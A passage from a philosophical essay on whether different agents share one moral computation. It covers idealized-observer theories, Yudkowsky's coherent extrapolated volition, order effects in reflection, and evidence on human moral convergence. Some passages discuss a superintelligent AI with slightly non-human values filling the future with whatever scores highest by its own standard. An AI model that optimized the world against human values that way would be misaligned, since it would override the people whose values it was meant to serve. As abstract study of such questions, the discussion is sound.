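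The result also depends on the idealization procedure, I. If the procedure changes nothing, only people who already agree will match. At the other extreme, it can replace the judge altogether. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) points out that someone could imagine a man called Fred as a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call this "extrapolation". A procedure that turned everyone into the same plant would make Bob, Sally and the paperclip maximizer agree about everything.

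### From an ideal observer to an ideal self

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If Bob excuses his brother's lie and Sally doesn't, Firth would refer them both to this observer rather than to improved versions of themselves. That may be good advice, but it can't show whether loyalty to his brother was part of Bob's standard, because Firth's definition already excludes such loyalty.

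Other philosophers idealize the particular person. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. His bird study among the Hopi did not include this check. Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a refinement, which crazy88 and a co-author explain on the website LessWrong. A man who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but his fully informed self wouldn't want to look them up, because he would already know them. Railton therefore identifies a person's good with what his informed self would want his actual self to want. I(A) needs the same refinement, since its verdicts have to be about what people should do with the knowledge they have.

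Brandt and Railton offered these as accounts of what is rational or good for one person, which don't require different people to agree. David Lewis's 1989 account of value is about what "we" would be disposed to desire to desire, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He allowed that people might differ in these dispositions.

Michael Smith made agreement part of the meaning of moral claims. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that when people say there is a reason to do something, they imply that all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it done. On his view, without this convergence there would be no moral reasons, and everyone who claimed to have one would be mistaken. Richard Chappell, in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, similarly called it essential to the concept of morality that all fully reasonable agents share its standards.

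This is much stronger than the unity claim, which concerns only humans. If Bob and Sally still disagreed after idealization, each might be right about a different question on Yudkowsky's view, but on Smith's view neither would have a moral reason for their verdict.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposed that a superintelligent AI's goal should be to act on what humans would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that although Fred has decided on A, his *volition* is for B.

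Yudkowsky introduced three quantities for harder cases and admitted that they were ad hoc. *Spread* is the unpredictability of a volition, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would want a banana if he didn't get one but not if he did. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual Fred. He would readily accept a short-distance volition, but would need a lot of education and argument to accept a medium-distance one. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to him.

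Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. This is a rationalization, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve, and calls this a medium-distance volition.

Spread, muddle and distance all complicate the convergence criterion. Spread makes I(Fred) a range of possible judges instead of one. Muddle may leave no stable verdict to compare with anyone else's. And the greater the distance, the less an agreement between I(Fred) and I(Sally) reveals about Fred and Sally as they are now. Yudkowsky was wary of distance for a related reason. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now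 understand. He thinks this may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

In the 2004 proposal, convergence helps to determine what the AI should do, but it doesn't make an act right. As LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* explains, rightness depends only on the speaker's own extrapolation. When Yudkowsky's Sally predicts that most humans would agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments, the prediction supports her belief that she and Bob are asking the same question. If the prediction turned out to be false, she would learn only that Bob had been asking a different question, and her own verdict on abortion could still be correct.

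Agreement can be weak even as evidence of a shared computation. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people as if they had grown up together, because social life is part of what makes them kinder. But if Bob and Sally agree only after centuries in the same improved society, the society may have produced the agreement. An observer testing whether they share a computation today would do better to idealize them separately.

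### The pill in both directions

Yudkowsky's test is whether a fully informed psychopath would take a pill that gave him ordinary concern for others. This avoids the need to compare every verdict. He has to choose before the pill takes effect. Otherwise the test would be worthless, since a strong enough drug could make anyone agree with anyone.

The reason for choosing the pill matters too. A psychopath in prison might take it because he expects it to earn him parole, which would show only that he wants to get out. To share a moral frame, he would have to think, while still a psychopath, that he ought to care about other people. The pill must also alter a moral standard. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would tell gay people that they would take a pill to change their orientation if they were fully informed. Refusing that pill wouldn't show that their morality differed from anyone else's,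 because orientation isn't a moral standard.

Another commenter, Sebastian Hagen, raised the opposite case of people who would choose to become psychopaths. Jadagul, who had said that his highest goal was his own happiness, found this difficult. He first thought that he would be miserable as a psychopath, but then realized that by hypothesis he wouldn't be. He eventually decided that the psychopath would be someone else, whose happiness he might not care about.

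Suppose we offer each person a pill that would give him the other's outlook. There are four possible results.

| | Ordinary person refuses | Ordinary person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychopath accepts** | Both favour concern for others | Each favours the other's outlook |
| **Psychopath refuses** | Each favours his own outlook | Both favour indifference |

Yudkowsky had the top left result in mind. In the top right, the psychopath passes the original test, but the two still disagree, and after swapping outlooks they might both want to swap back. In the bottom right they agree, so by the same reasoning the ordinary person is the one who has been misapplying a shared standard. Most people would sooner conclude that the idealization had gone wrong. They may well be right, but they would be judging the idealization by its result.

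### Changing the judge too much

Almost every account of idealization includes full information. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) argues that this is a much bigger change than it sounds, because no human brain could hold all that information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that probably isn't conscious and that he can't explain to the original Joe. Galaxy Joe says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has turned into an alien.

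We could start with an ant instead and enlarge its mind until it knew as much as galaxy Joe. If the two then agreed about everything, their agreement would hardly show that ants and humans run the same moral computation, since it could have come entirely from what we added.

One of Carlsmith's readers suggested idealizing in small steps, where the judge at each stage approves the next step. This rules out the ant, which can't approve anything, and prevents an idealizer from imposing a change the judge would reject. But the reader conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments.

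Whether two agents agree after idealization can depend on what the idealization procedure includes, as Carlsmith's example of a novel shows. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Suppose Bob is an altruist whom the novel would convert, and Sally is already an egoist. They may well agree after idealization if the procedure includes reading the novel, but they won't if it doesn't.

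Carlsmith considers a test for telling persuasion from manipulation, under which an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. The test would exclude an orator who could convince anyone of anything, but not the novel, which works because of its message. It would also cast doubt on ordinary attachments. Most people who love the town where they grew up would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

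### Two arguments in two orders

An idealization can also separate agents who were identical. Suppose Ruth is considering whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient. She gives honesty and kindness a strength of 0.5 each. One good argument supports each principle, and hearing that argument adds 0.3 to the principle's strength. But once a principle is above 0.7, Ruth is confident enough in it to dismiss the argument for the other.

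If Ruth hears the argument for honesty first, honesty rises to 0.8. She then dismisses the argument for kindness, so kindness stays at 0.5 and she forbids the lie. If she hears the argument for kindness first, she ends with kindness at 0.8 and honesty at 0.5, and she permits the lie. An exact copy of Ruth who heard the arguments in the opposite order would disagree with her. According to the criterion, Ruth and her copy didn't run the same computation even before they heard the arguments, when they were identical.

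Chappell, who had raised this worry about Bob, expected it to be common among real people.

One remedy is to use the same order for everyone. Ruth and her copy would then always agree, but the order chosen would affect whether she matched other people. Suppose Tom follows the same rules but starts with kindness at only 0.3.

| | Honesty argument first | Kindness argument first |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Honesty 0.8, kindness 0.5: forbids | Honesty 0.5, kindness 0.8: permits |
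| **Tom** | Honesty 0.8, kindness 0.3: forbids | Honesty 0.8, kindness 0.6: forbids |

Hearing about kindness first moves Tom only to 0.6, so he still listens to the argument for honesty. He and Ruth match on this case if everyone hears about honesty first, but not if everyone hears about kindness first.

We could instead treat Ruth's dismissal of the second argument as an error and make her take both arguments seriously. Both principles then reach 0.8 in either order, so they tie. But dismissing an argument isn't always an error. Someone convinced that slavery is wrong may be right to ignore a clever defence of it, and the idealizer has to decide whether Ruth's confidence is more like that person's or just closed-mindedness.

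A third option is to idealize each person in every order and compare the sets of verdicts. Ruth's set is {forbid, permit} and Tom's is {forbid}. If two people match only when their sets are identical, Ruth always matches her copy, but two people with her set could still disagree permanently without either having made a mistake. If people match whenever their sets overlap, Ruth matches Tom, and she also matches Una, who starts with honesty at 0.3 and kindness at 0.5 and always permits the lie. But Tom and Una don't match each other, so the problem with chains returns.

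### Sobel, Rosati and Chappell

David Sobel raised four objections to full-information accounts of a person's good in 1994, and most of them apply to moral verdicts too. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time. Bob at 20 and Bob at 50 may have different idealized selves, and picking one would be arbitrary.

In his next two objections, Sobel assumes that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An idealizer might respond by having a person live each life in turn, with amnesia between them, and restoring all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that the final self may still be unable to evaluate each life as it was, and that the process might drive the person insane. Amnesia wouldn't settle Ruth's case either. If she forgot each argument before hearing the other, she would find each persuasive,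 but she would still have to decide between them once both memories were restored.

Crazy88 and a co-author answer these three objections with a proposal inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament that votes and trades. They admit that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". They also admit that the proposal may not answer Sobel's fourth objection, that an idealized self might be so used to perfection that it thinks the actual person would be better off dead.

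They defend the parliament as a way to estimate what someone values, not as a definition of value. This is a good reply for an adviser who wants to help Ruth, but it is less useful for a criterion of sameness, which has to settle what a correct answer would be. Half of Ruth's parliament might forbid the lie and half permit it, and then her verdict would depend on the voting rules.

Connie Rosati's objection is about authority. According to Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) describes her related argument that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations, even though she may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that we can count those ideals among her motivations. This works well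 for Fred, who already believed that nobody should kill out of hatred. But it doesn't explain why an ideal should take priority when it conflicts with a desire. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and an idealization that removes the first gives priority to the second.

Chappell's stubborn Bob is a problem for this criterion too. If the idealization I supplies only facts and arguments, the idealized Bob will keep his contradiction, and under the criterion it will count as part of a different morality. If I includes brain surgery, someone has to decide which beliefs to remove. A defender's best option is probably to allow only repairs that fit standards Bob already applies elsewhere, and to accept that a Bob with no such standards has a different morality.

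### Who chooses the idealization

Carlsmith's main objection is that nothing seems to determine the right idealization procedure I. The facts about the world don't settle how much a judge should trust simple principles over intuitions, or why he should think when calm rather than when agitated. We could use the procedure each person endorses, but people are often torn about this, and they can make mistakes. Someone might endorse never questioning what he learned as a child, and he would then count as idealized while remaining ignorant. Bob and Sally might also endorse different procedures, and a disagreement after idealization might then come from that difference.

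Or we could use the idealization procedure that a person would endorse after idealization. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

One reply is to hope that most reasonable idealization procedures give the same result, which is partly an empirical prediction. Another is to tolerate some vagueness, just as some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him.

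The criterion can be vague in the same way. Bob and Sally match on a case if their verdicts agree under every reasonable idealization, and they differ if their verdicts disagree under every one. Otherwise there is no definite answer. This would probably work well for eating bricks or torturing cats, but it could easily leave the question open for abortion.

Besides tolerating vagueness, Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values by choosing which of their possible selves to trust. Even if Ruth learned in advance that one order of arguments would lead her to forbid the doctor's lie and the other to permit it, she would still have to choose which self to trust. If Carlsmith is right, she and her copy could know all the same facts and choose differently without either being mistaken.

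## Whether reflective humans would converge

Ruth and her copy are invented, so their case isn't evidence of how often reflection separates real people. To apply the convergence criterion to humans, suppose we settle on an idealization that gives people true beliefs, plenty of time and help in spotting their own errors. If the unity claim is true, Bob, Sally and nearly everyone else would then reach the same verdicts. Nobody has ever been idealized in this way, so all the evidence is indirect.

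### Six genes

The main argument for convergence comes from biology. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* starts from the fact that complex biological machinery depends on many genes working together. Suppose a mental faculty needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each gene, independently of the others. Then only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Almost nobody who carries one of the genes benefits from it, so natural selection can't make it more common. If 99% of people carry each gene, about 94% of people (0.99⁶) have the whole faculty.

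The rare person who has all six genes can't easily pass them on either. If she has one copy of each and her children inherit the genes independently, a child has a 1 in 64 (1/2⁶) chance of getting all six from her.

A complex faculty therefore has to evolve gene by gene. Gene A spreads because it is useful on its own. Once nearly everyone has it, a gene B that depends on A becomes useful and spreads too, and so on. By the time the faculty involves dozens of genes, the whole species has it, except for individuals in whom a mutation has broken it. Individuals can still differ in smaller ways, as birds that all have wings differ in how smooth their feathers are.

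This supports only the claim that people share the same machinery. A defender of the unity claim must also assume that moral judgment is a complex faculty of this kind, and that people with the same faculty would reach the same verdicts if they used it well.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that humans share the same psychological machinery even though each person is genetically unique. They argue that heritable psychological differences are mostly quantitative, meaning that people have the same components in slightly different strengths. They see many of these differences as by-products, for example of selection for varied body chemistry in response to disease.

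Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, keeping secrets and making promises. But these are shared capacities, and two peoples who both make promises can disagree about when it is right to break one.

### Objections to the evolutionary argument

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a gene B that depends on gene A can spread before A is nearly universal. It might be enough for 20% of people to have A, provided that B does no harm without it. If B gives carriers of A 5% more surviving children, its average benefit is 1%, which selection can act on. This is a good objection for pairs of genes, but a gene that needs five others, each at 20%, works in only 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% of its carriers, so Yudkowsky's argument still holds for complex machinery.

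*Frequency-dependent selection* is a bigger problem. It occurs when a trait is an advantage while it is rare and a disadvantage once it is common. A cheat does well among trusting people but has few left to exploit once most people cheat, so both types can persist. Yudkowsky allows only one exception to psychological unity, differences between the sexes, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. He asks why the better design wouldn't win in any other case, and frequency dependence is one answer. Tooby and Cosmides argue that whole suites of genes can't differ from person to person in this way, but a single gene might still switch between two designs that everyone carries, as happens with sex. Humans could then have several stable moral temperaments, though the six-gene calculation doesn't show whether they do.

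Smaller changes can also spread quickly. Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who think humans have evolved rapidly since the invention of farming, grant that there hasn't been time for new complex adaptations. They point to simpler changes, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult. Roughly 7,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for it, and now about 80% of people there do. Digesting milk is very different from moral judgment, but the example shows that people can share a design and still differ greatly in particular traits.

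Reflection may not remove such differences. Fost (2014), in *Are there psychological species?*, argues that people's reasoning processes differ and that these differences are heritable. If he is right, people would be trying to correct their differences with reasoning processes that also differ.

The step from shared machinery to shared verdicts is the weakest part of the argument. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology from the psychology she ends up with, which also depends on her environment. They give the example of ants, where diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. The same moral faculty might likewise develop different standards in people with different childhoods. Bob and Sally could then disagree even with full information, because learning about Sally's childhood wouldn't necessarily give Bob the standards she developed in it.

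Shared machinery can even cause disagreement. If everyone has the same tendency to favour relatives, Bob will want the last place in a lifeboat for his brother and Sally will want it for hers. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that what all humans have in common doesn't help in criticizing a human's moral view, because no human could hold a view that was really contrary to human nature.

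### Where the train lines divide

People who agree about every case they have encountered may still disagree about more unusual ones. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) begins with the example of physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, so "strong" is a useful word, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

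Alexander thinks "happiness" works similarly. A child learns the word from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness means rating one's life highly or feeling cheerful, because the millionaire does both and the prisoner does neither. Scandinavian countries rank highest in surveys of how people rate their lives, while Latin American countries rank highest in surveys of positive emotion. Two people who learned the word from the same examples might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

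Alexander thinks people learn morality this way too. Nearly every moral system approves of charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people find a system plausible only if it fits such cases. He compares these cases to the stretch of railway between Balboa Park and West Oakland in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several lines run together and a passenger doesn't need to know which one he is on. Further along, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarianism taken to its extreme might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might require everyone to sing God's praises forever. A believer would find the rats abominable rather than second best. Alexander therefore doubts that strength is the right comparison, because people with great grip strength still have fairly strong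 arms.

Carlsmith uses the train lines in *An Even Deeper Atheism* to apply one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to humans. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile. An extremely powerful AI with nearly human values but, say, no dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever, and Yudkowsky thinks almost everything of value would be lost. The general idea is that two standards can match closely on the options people normally have but differ over a much larger range. An agent powerful enough to search that larger range will choose whatever scores highest by its own standard, and that choice may score no better by the other standard than one picked at random.

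This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of pleasant illusions inside a machine. If they still felt this way after reflection, they would be much like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would create a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarians an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other about which kind of pleasure is best.

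A defender of the unity claim can reply that all these people would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. He grants that the fragility argument needs a better account of when two standards diverge, and he expects many humans would create a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would. He also cites an objection from Katja Grace. Computer programs trained to generate human faces almost never leave out the nose, even though someone could call faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. The differences that actually occur between humans might similarly do little damage.

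Carlsmith's argument suggests that idealized humans might disagree about much more than matters of taste like pizza toppings. A defender of convergence could limit the claim to cases people actually face, since Bob and Sally are arguing about abortion, not what to do with a galaxy. But the superintelligent AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal might well have to decide what to do with galaxies.

Some people may have no verdict on these cases. Alexander says he tries to follow every moral system at once, so when the systems diverge, the conclusion of each seems repugnant to him. Without a verdict from him, an observer couldn't tell whether he agreed with anyone else.

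### Walking for a hundred miles

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are pessimistic about whether most people, in reasonably good conditions, would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. This is more than the convergence criterion requires, because idealized people could agree and all be wrong, or agree and not act. But much of the essay is about whether they would agree.

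MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much moral disagreement is about facts, and that AI advisers could help people correct factual errors and faulty reasoning. But they think present agreement is weak evidence of future convergence. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital today. With much more advanced technology, the person who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the other might think this worse than an ordinary life.

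People also conform to avoid the consequences of dissent. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. So agreement can come from pressure as well as from reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are similarly cautious about moral progress. Liberal values have spread widely, but this might have gone differently if another country had industrialized first or won a major war. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

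"When Do Two Agents Run the Same Moral Computation?" adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far. By analogy, two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Suppose two people's views start one unit apart, and each round of reflection multiplies the gap by *r*. After 50 rounds, the gap is about 0.005 if *r* is 0.9, still 1 if *r* is 1, and about 117 if *r* is 1.1. Anyone who expects convergence or divergence therefore needs a reason to think that *r* is below or above 1, respectively.

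MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about convergence mainly because ethics has many "free parameters", details that nothing seems to force people to settle in the same way. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had, and on which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If moral realism is true, the moral facts could lead both to the same answer, though they might not want to act on it. If it is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to agree on every detail. Yudkowsky's account is closer to the second case, because it makes what is right depend on the speaker's starting point.

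This is a convincing argument against exact agreement on every case, but it is much weaker against agreement about lying to customers or whipping slaves, because people can judge those cases without knowing what the best possible experience is.

### A dictator's values

In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defended a more optimistic view using a hard example. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* asks what Putin would do with the world if he could learn anything, become wiser and stop worrying about staying in power. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", the name of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal.)

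Habryka thinks people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. A dictator has to crush rivals and buy off cronies to keep power, whatever he would otherwise prefer. Putin presumably has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans would recognize. Even a desire for revenge might not spoil much of the future, because someone who hates Bob can torture the one Bob who exists and has little reason to create trillions more. Habryka concludes that Putin's extrapolated values would probably produce a good future, and a far better one than the values of a non-human mammal or a current AI model left to itself would.

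Habryka explicitly allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect, so Putin could fail the convergence criterion and still create a future that most people would like.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that some people enjoy terrorizing others and wouldn't accept adoration as a substitute. He added that a religious zealot might want sinners to suffer in hell as part of a just world, and might keep wanting this after he stopped believing in God. He also thought a very selfish dictator might leave most of the universe unused and keep only a small circle of people at his mercy. He considered a future in which Putin controlled a highly capable AI worse than human extinction. Habryka replied that nearly everyone with an intact mind would want true beliefs, and that a taste for terror probably wouldn't grow with the resources available. Habryka was at least 90% confident about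 Putin.

Neither side had data on what people would want after reflection. Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could help, since his case would be weaker if people wanted to go on believing false things. But a survey would record what people now think they would want. The result of reflection might also depend on the order of events, as it did for Ruth. A dictator might give up his hatred if he first learned that the people he hated had done nothing wrong, but make it permanent if he first gained the power to lock in his values.

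Another reader suggested asking whether someone would still want a thing if it stopped making him feel good. Most people would stop watching a film they didn't enjoy, but parents look after their children even when it is miserable. If a tyrant wants power over others mainly for the feeling it gives him, the feeling alone might satisfy him, and nobody would have to suffer. Habryka had doubts about this test because almost any preference can be redescribed as a desire for the enjoyment of satisfying it.

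Habryka's main critic also suggested that cruelty is part of ordinary human values. If that is right and cruelty survives reflection, Putin and his victims might run the same moral computation. The unity claim would then be true, but the shared verdicts might horrify most people today.

### Philosophers and voters

Professional philosophers have spent years on moral arguments, but they still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of consequentialism, deontology (which is based on duties) and virtue ethics (which is based on good character). If reflection reliably led to one theory, we might expect more agreement by now.

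But people who disagree about theories can still agree about verdicts, as Clara and David did about promises. In the same survey, most philosophers would divert the trolley in the switch case, and far fewer would push the man in the footbridge case. Philosophers are also far from ideal judges, since the order in which they see cases affects their verdicts as much as other people's. Their profession may even preserve disagreement, because a philosopher can make a career out of defending a view that most colleagues reject. However, similar education may explain some of their agreement.

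Deliberation experiments test ordinary people. In 2019, America in One Room gathered about 500 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend. They read briefing materials, discussed policies in moderated small groups, and questioned experts. James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, including several on immigration.

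In the earlier model's terms, *r* was below 1 for many of these proposals that weekend. But everyone had read the same materials, and it is harder to hold an extreme position in front of strangers who disagree politely. The voters were also discussing policies, so they may have moved closer by learning the same facts about what those policies would do. If so, the gap might stop shrinking once they had no more facts to learn.

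## Same structure with different weights or settings

Suppose the voters in Dallas had stayed until they agreed on every relevant fact, but some still disagreed about immigration. They might all be thinking in the same way, with some giving more weight to avoiding harm and others to loyalty towards fellow citizens. A defender of the unity claim could say that they all run one moral computation with different settings.

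Let F be a procedure that takes a setting p and a case x and returns the verdict F(p, x). The parameter criterion is then:

A and B run the same moral computation if and only if, for some settings p_A and p_B, A reaches every verdict by computing F(p_A, x) and B reaches every verdict by computing F(p_B, x).

A setting, or *parameter*, might be a weight, a threshold or a two-position switch. This criterion can conflict with the convergence criterion. Ruth and Tom follow the same rules and differ only in how strongly they favour kindness at the start, so they run the same computation even when they reach opposite verdicts about the doctor's lie. Clara and David agree about every case but probably run different computations, because she ranks outcomes and he applies duties.

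### Harm against loyalty

Nora and Omar are advising someone whose colleague has been skipping safety checks. Option X is to report the colleague, and option Y is to deal with it privately. Both advisers score X at 8 for harm avoided and 2 for loyalty, and Y at 3 and 9. Nora weights harm avoided at 0.7 and loyalty at 0.3, while Omar weights them at 0.4 and 0.6.

| | X (8, 2) | Y (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
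| **Nora** | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8 |
| **Omar** | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6 |

Nora prefers X and Omar prefers Y, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. A point of harm avoided is worth about 2.3 points of loyalty to Nora (0.7/0.3) but only about 0.67 to Omar (0.4/0.6). Choosing X over Y gains 5 points of harm avoided and loses 7 points of loyalty, or 1.4 points of loyalty per point of harm avoided. Nora accepts this trade because 1.4 is below 2.3, and Omar rejects it because 1.4 is above 0.67. They agree whenever the loyalty lost per point of harm avoided is below 0.67 or above 2.3, and whenever one option is better on both counts.

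To see how often Nora and Omar disagree, we can draw each person's weights as an arrow on a graph, with harm avoided on the horizontal axis and loyalty on the vertical. Nora's arrow is about 23 degrees above the horizontal and Omar's is about 56, so they are about 33 degrees apart. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, Nora and Omar disagree on 33/180, or about 18%, of pairs. People seldom argue about pairs in which one option is better on both counts, and if we leave those out, the figure rises to 33/90, or about 37%.

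Random errors could produce the same rate, as they did earlier for Bob and Sally, but Nora and Omar would disagree about the same trade-offs if someone asked them again next week.

How much their different weights matter depends on the options. Suppose Nora has to let Omar choose from all the options where h + l = 10, with h for harm avoided, l for loyalty, and neither below zero. Gaining a point of one always means losing a point of the other, so each person chooses an extreme, either all h or all l. Now suppose the options are those where h² + l² = 100. Near either end of this curve, gaining a little more of the larger value means giving up a lot of the smaller one, so both people choose a mixture.

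| Options | Nora would choose | Omar would choose | Nora's score for her choice | Nora's score for Omar's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + l = 10 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| h² + l² = 100 | (9.2, 3.9) | (5.5, 8.3) | 7.6 | 6.4 |

By her own standard, Nora loses 4 points in the first case and only about 1.2 in the second, though the two sets of weights are the same in both. The straight line resembles Alexander's train lines after they divide. But someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would choose (10, 0) from the line, as Nora does, so she would lose nothing by letting him choose.

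*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk, 2018) models people as choosing the outcome with the highest value, where the value depends on the weights each person gives to abstract concepts such as kin. It treats each person as a member of a group with similar principles, so a few observed decisions are enough to estimate someone's weights usefully. But the model assumes that everyone shares this structure. Fitting it to someone who decided in a completely different way would still produce a set of weights, though they might predict his decisions badly.

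### Universal moral grammar

The best-known proposal for a shared moral procedure with settings draws on linguistics. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) point out in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* that children follow this rule without being taught it. Noam Chomsky explains facts like this by proposing that children are born with principles that every human language obeys.

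On one version of his theory, languages also differ in a limited number of parameters. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, while Japanese puts the corresponding words after. A single parameter could account for both differences, and a child could work out its setting from a few sentences. Limiting the number of parameters makes learning easier because it rules out most imaginable languages.

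John Rawls suggested in 1971 that people's sense of justice might resemble their sense of grammar. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) took up this idea, which holds that humans have an innate moral faculty whose principles they can use but often can't state. Susan Dwyer (2006) proposed that a child's environment sets the parameters of these principles, giving each child a "moral idiolect", or personal version of morality. Hauser and colleagues similarly suggested that every culture starts with the same principles and creates its own exceptions by adjusting parameters. For example, all cultures generally forbid killing, but some have permitted or even required it to restore a family's honour.

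John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) describes people as intuitive lawyers who unconsciously apply the doctrine of double effect and a rule against intentional battery, roughly deliberate harmful contact without consent. Mikhail claimed only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty from the evidence then available.

Much of that evidence comes from trolley cases. Hauser and colleagues put four of them to about 5,000 people online and, to avoid order effects, analysed only the first case each person judged. Of those asked about diverting the trolley, 89% called it permissible, compared with 11% of those asked about pushing the man. These two cases differ in several ways, but the other two are much more alike. In both, a bystander, Ned or Oscar, can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a loop, which rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people. Ned's loop has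 a man on it who is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Oscar's loop has a heavy object that would stop it, with a man standing in front of the object. The man's death would be a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar. People called the act permissible in 55% of answers about Ned and 72% about Oscar, and only 13% of people gave an adequate explanation for treating the two differently.

The same difference appeared in every demographic group large enough to test, including men, women, Protestants and people with no religion. But a pattern found in every group need not exist in every person. Different people judged Ned and Oscar, so by the arithmetic used earlier for the disease problem, the share who would give the two cases different verdicts could be as low as 17% or as high as 73%. Up to 83% of people might therefore treat the cases alike. We can't tell from the percentages whether these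 people have the same rule but give it too little weight to change their verdict, or don't have the rule at all.

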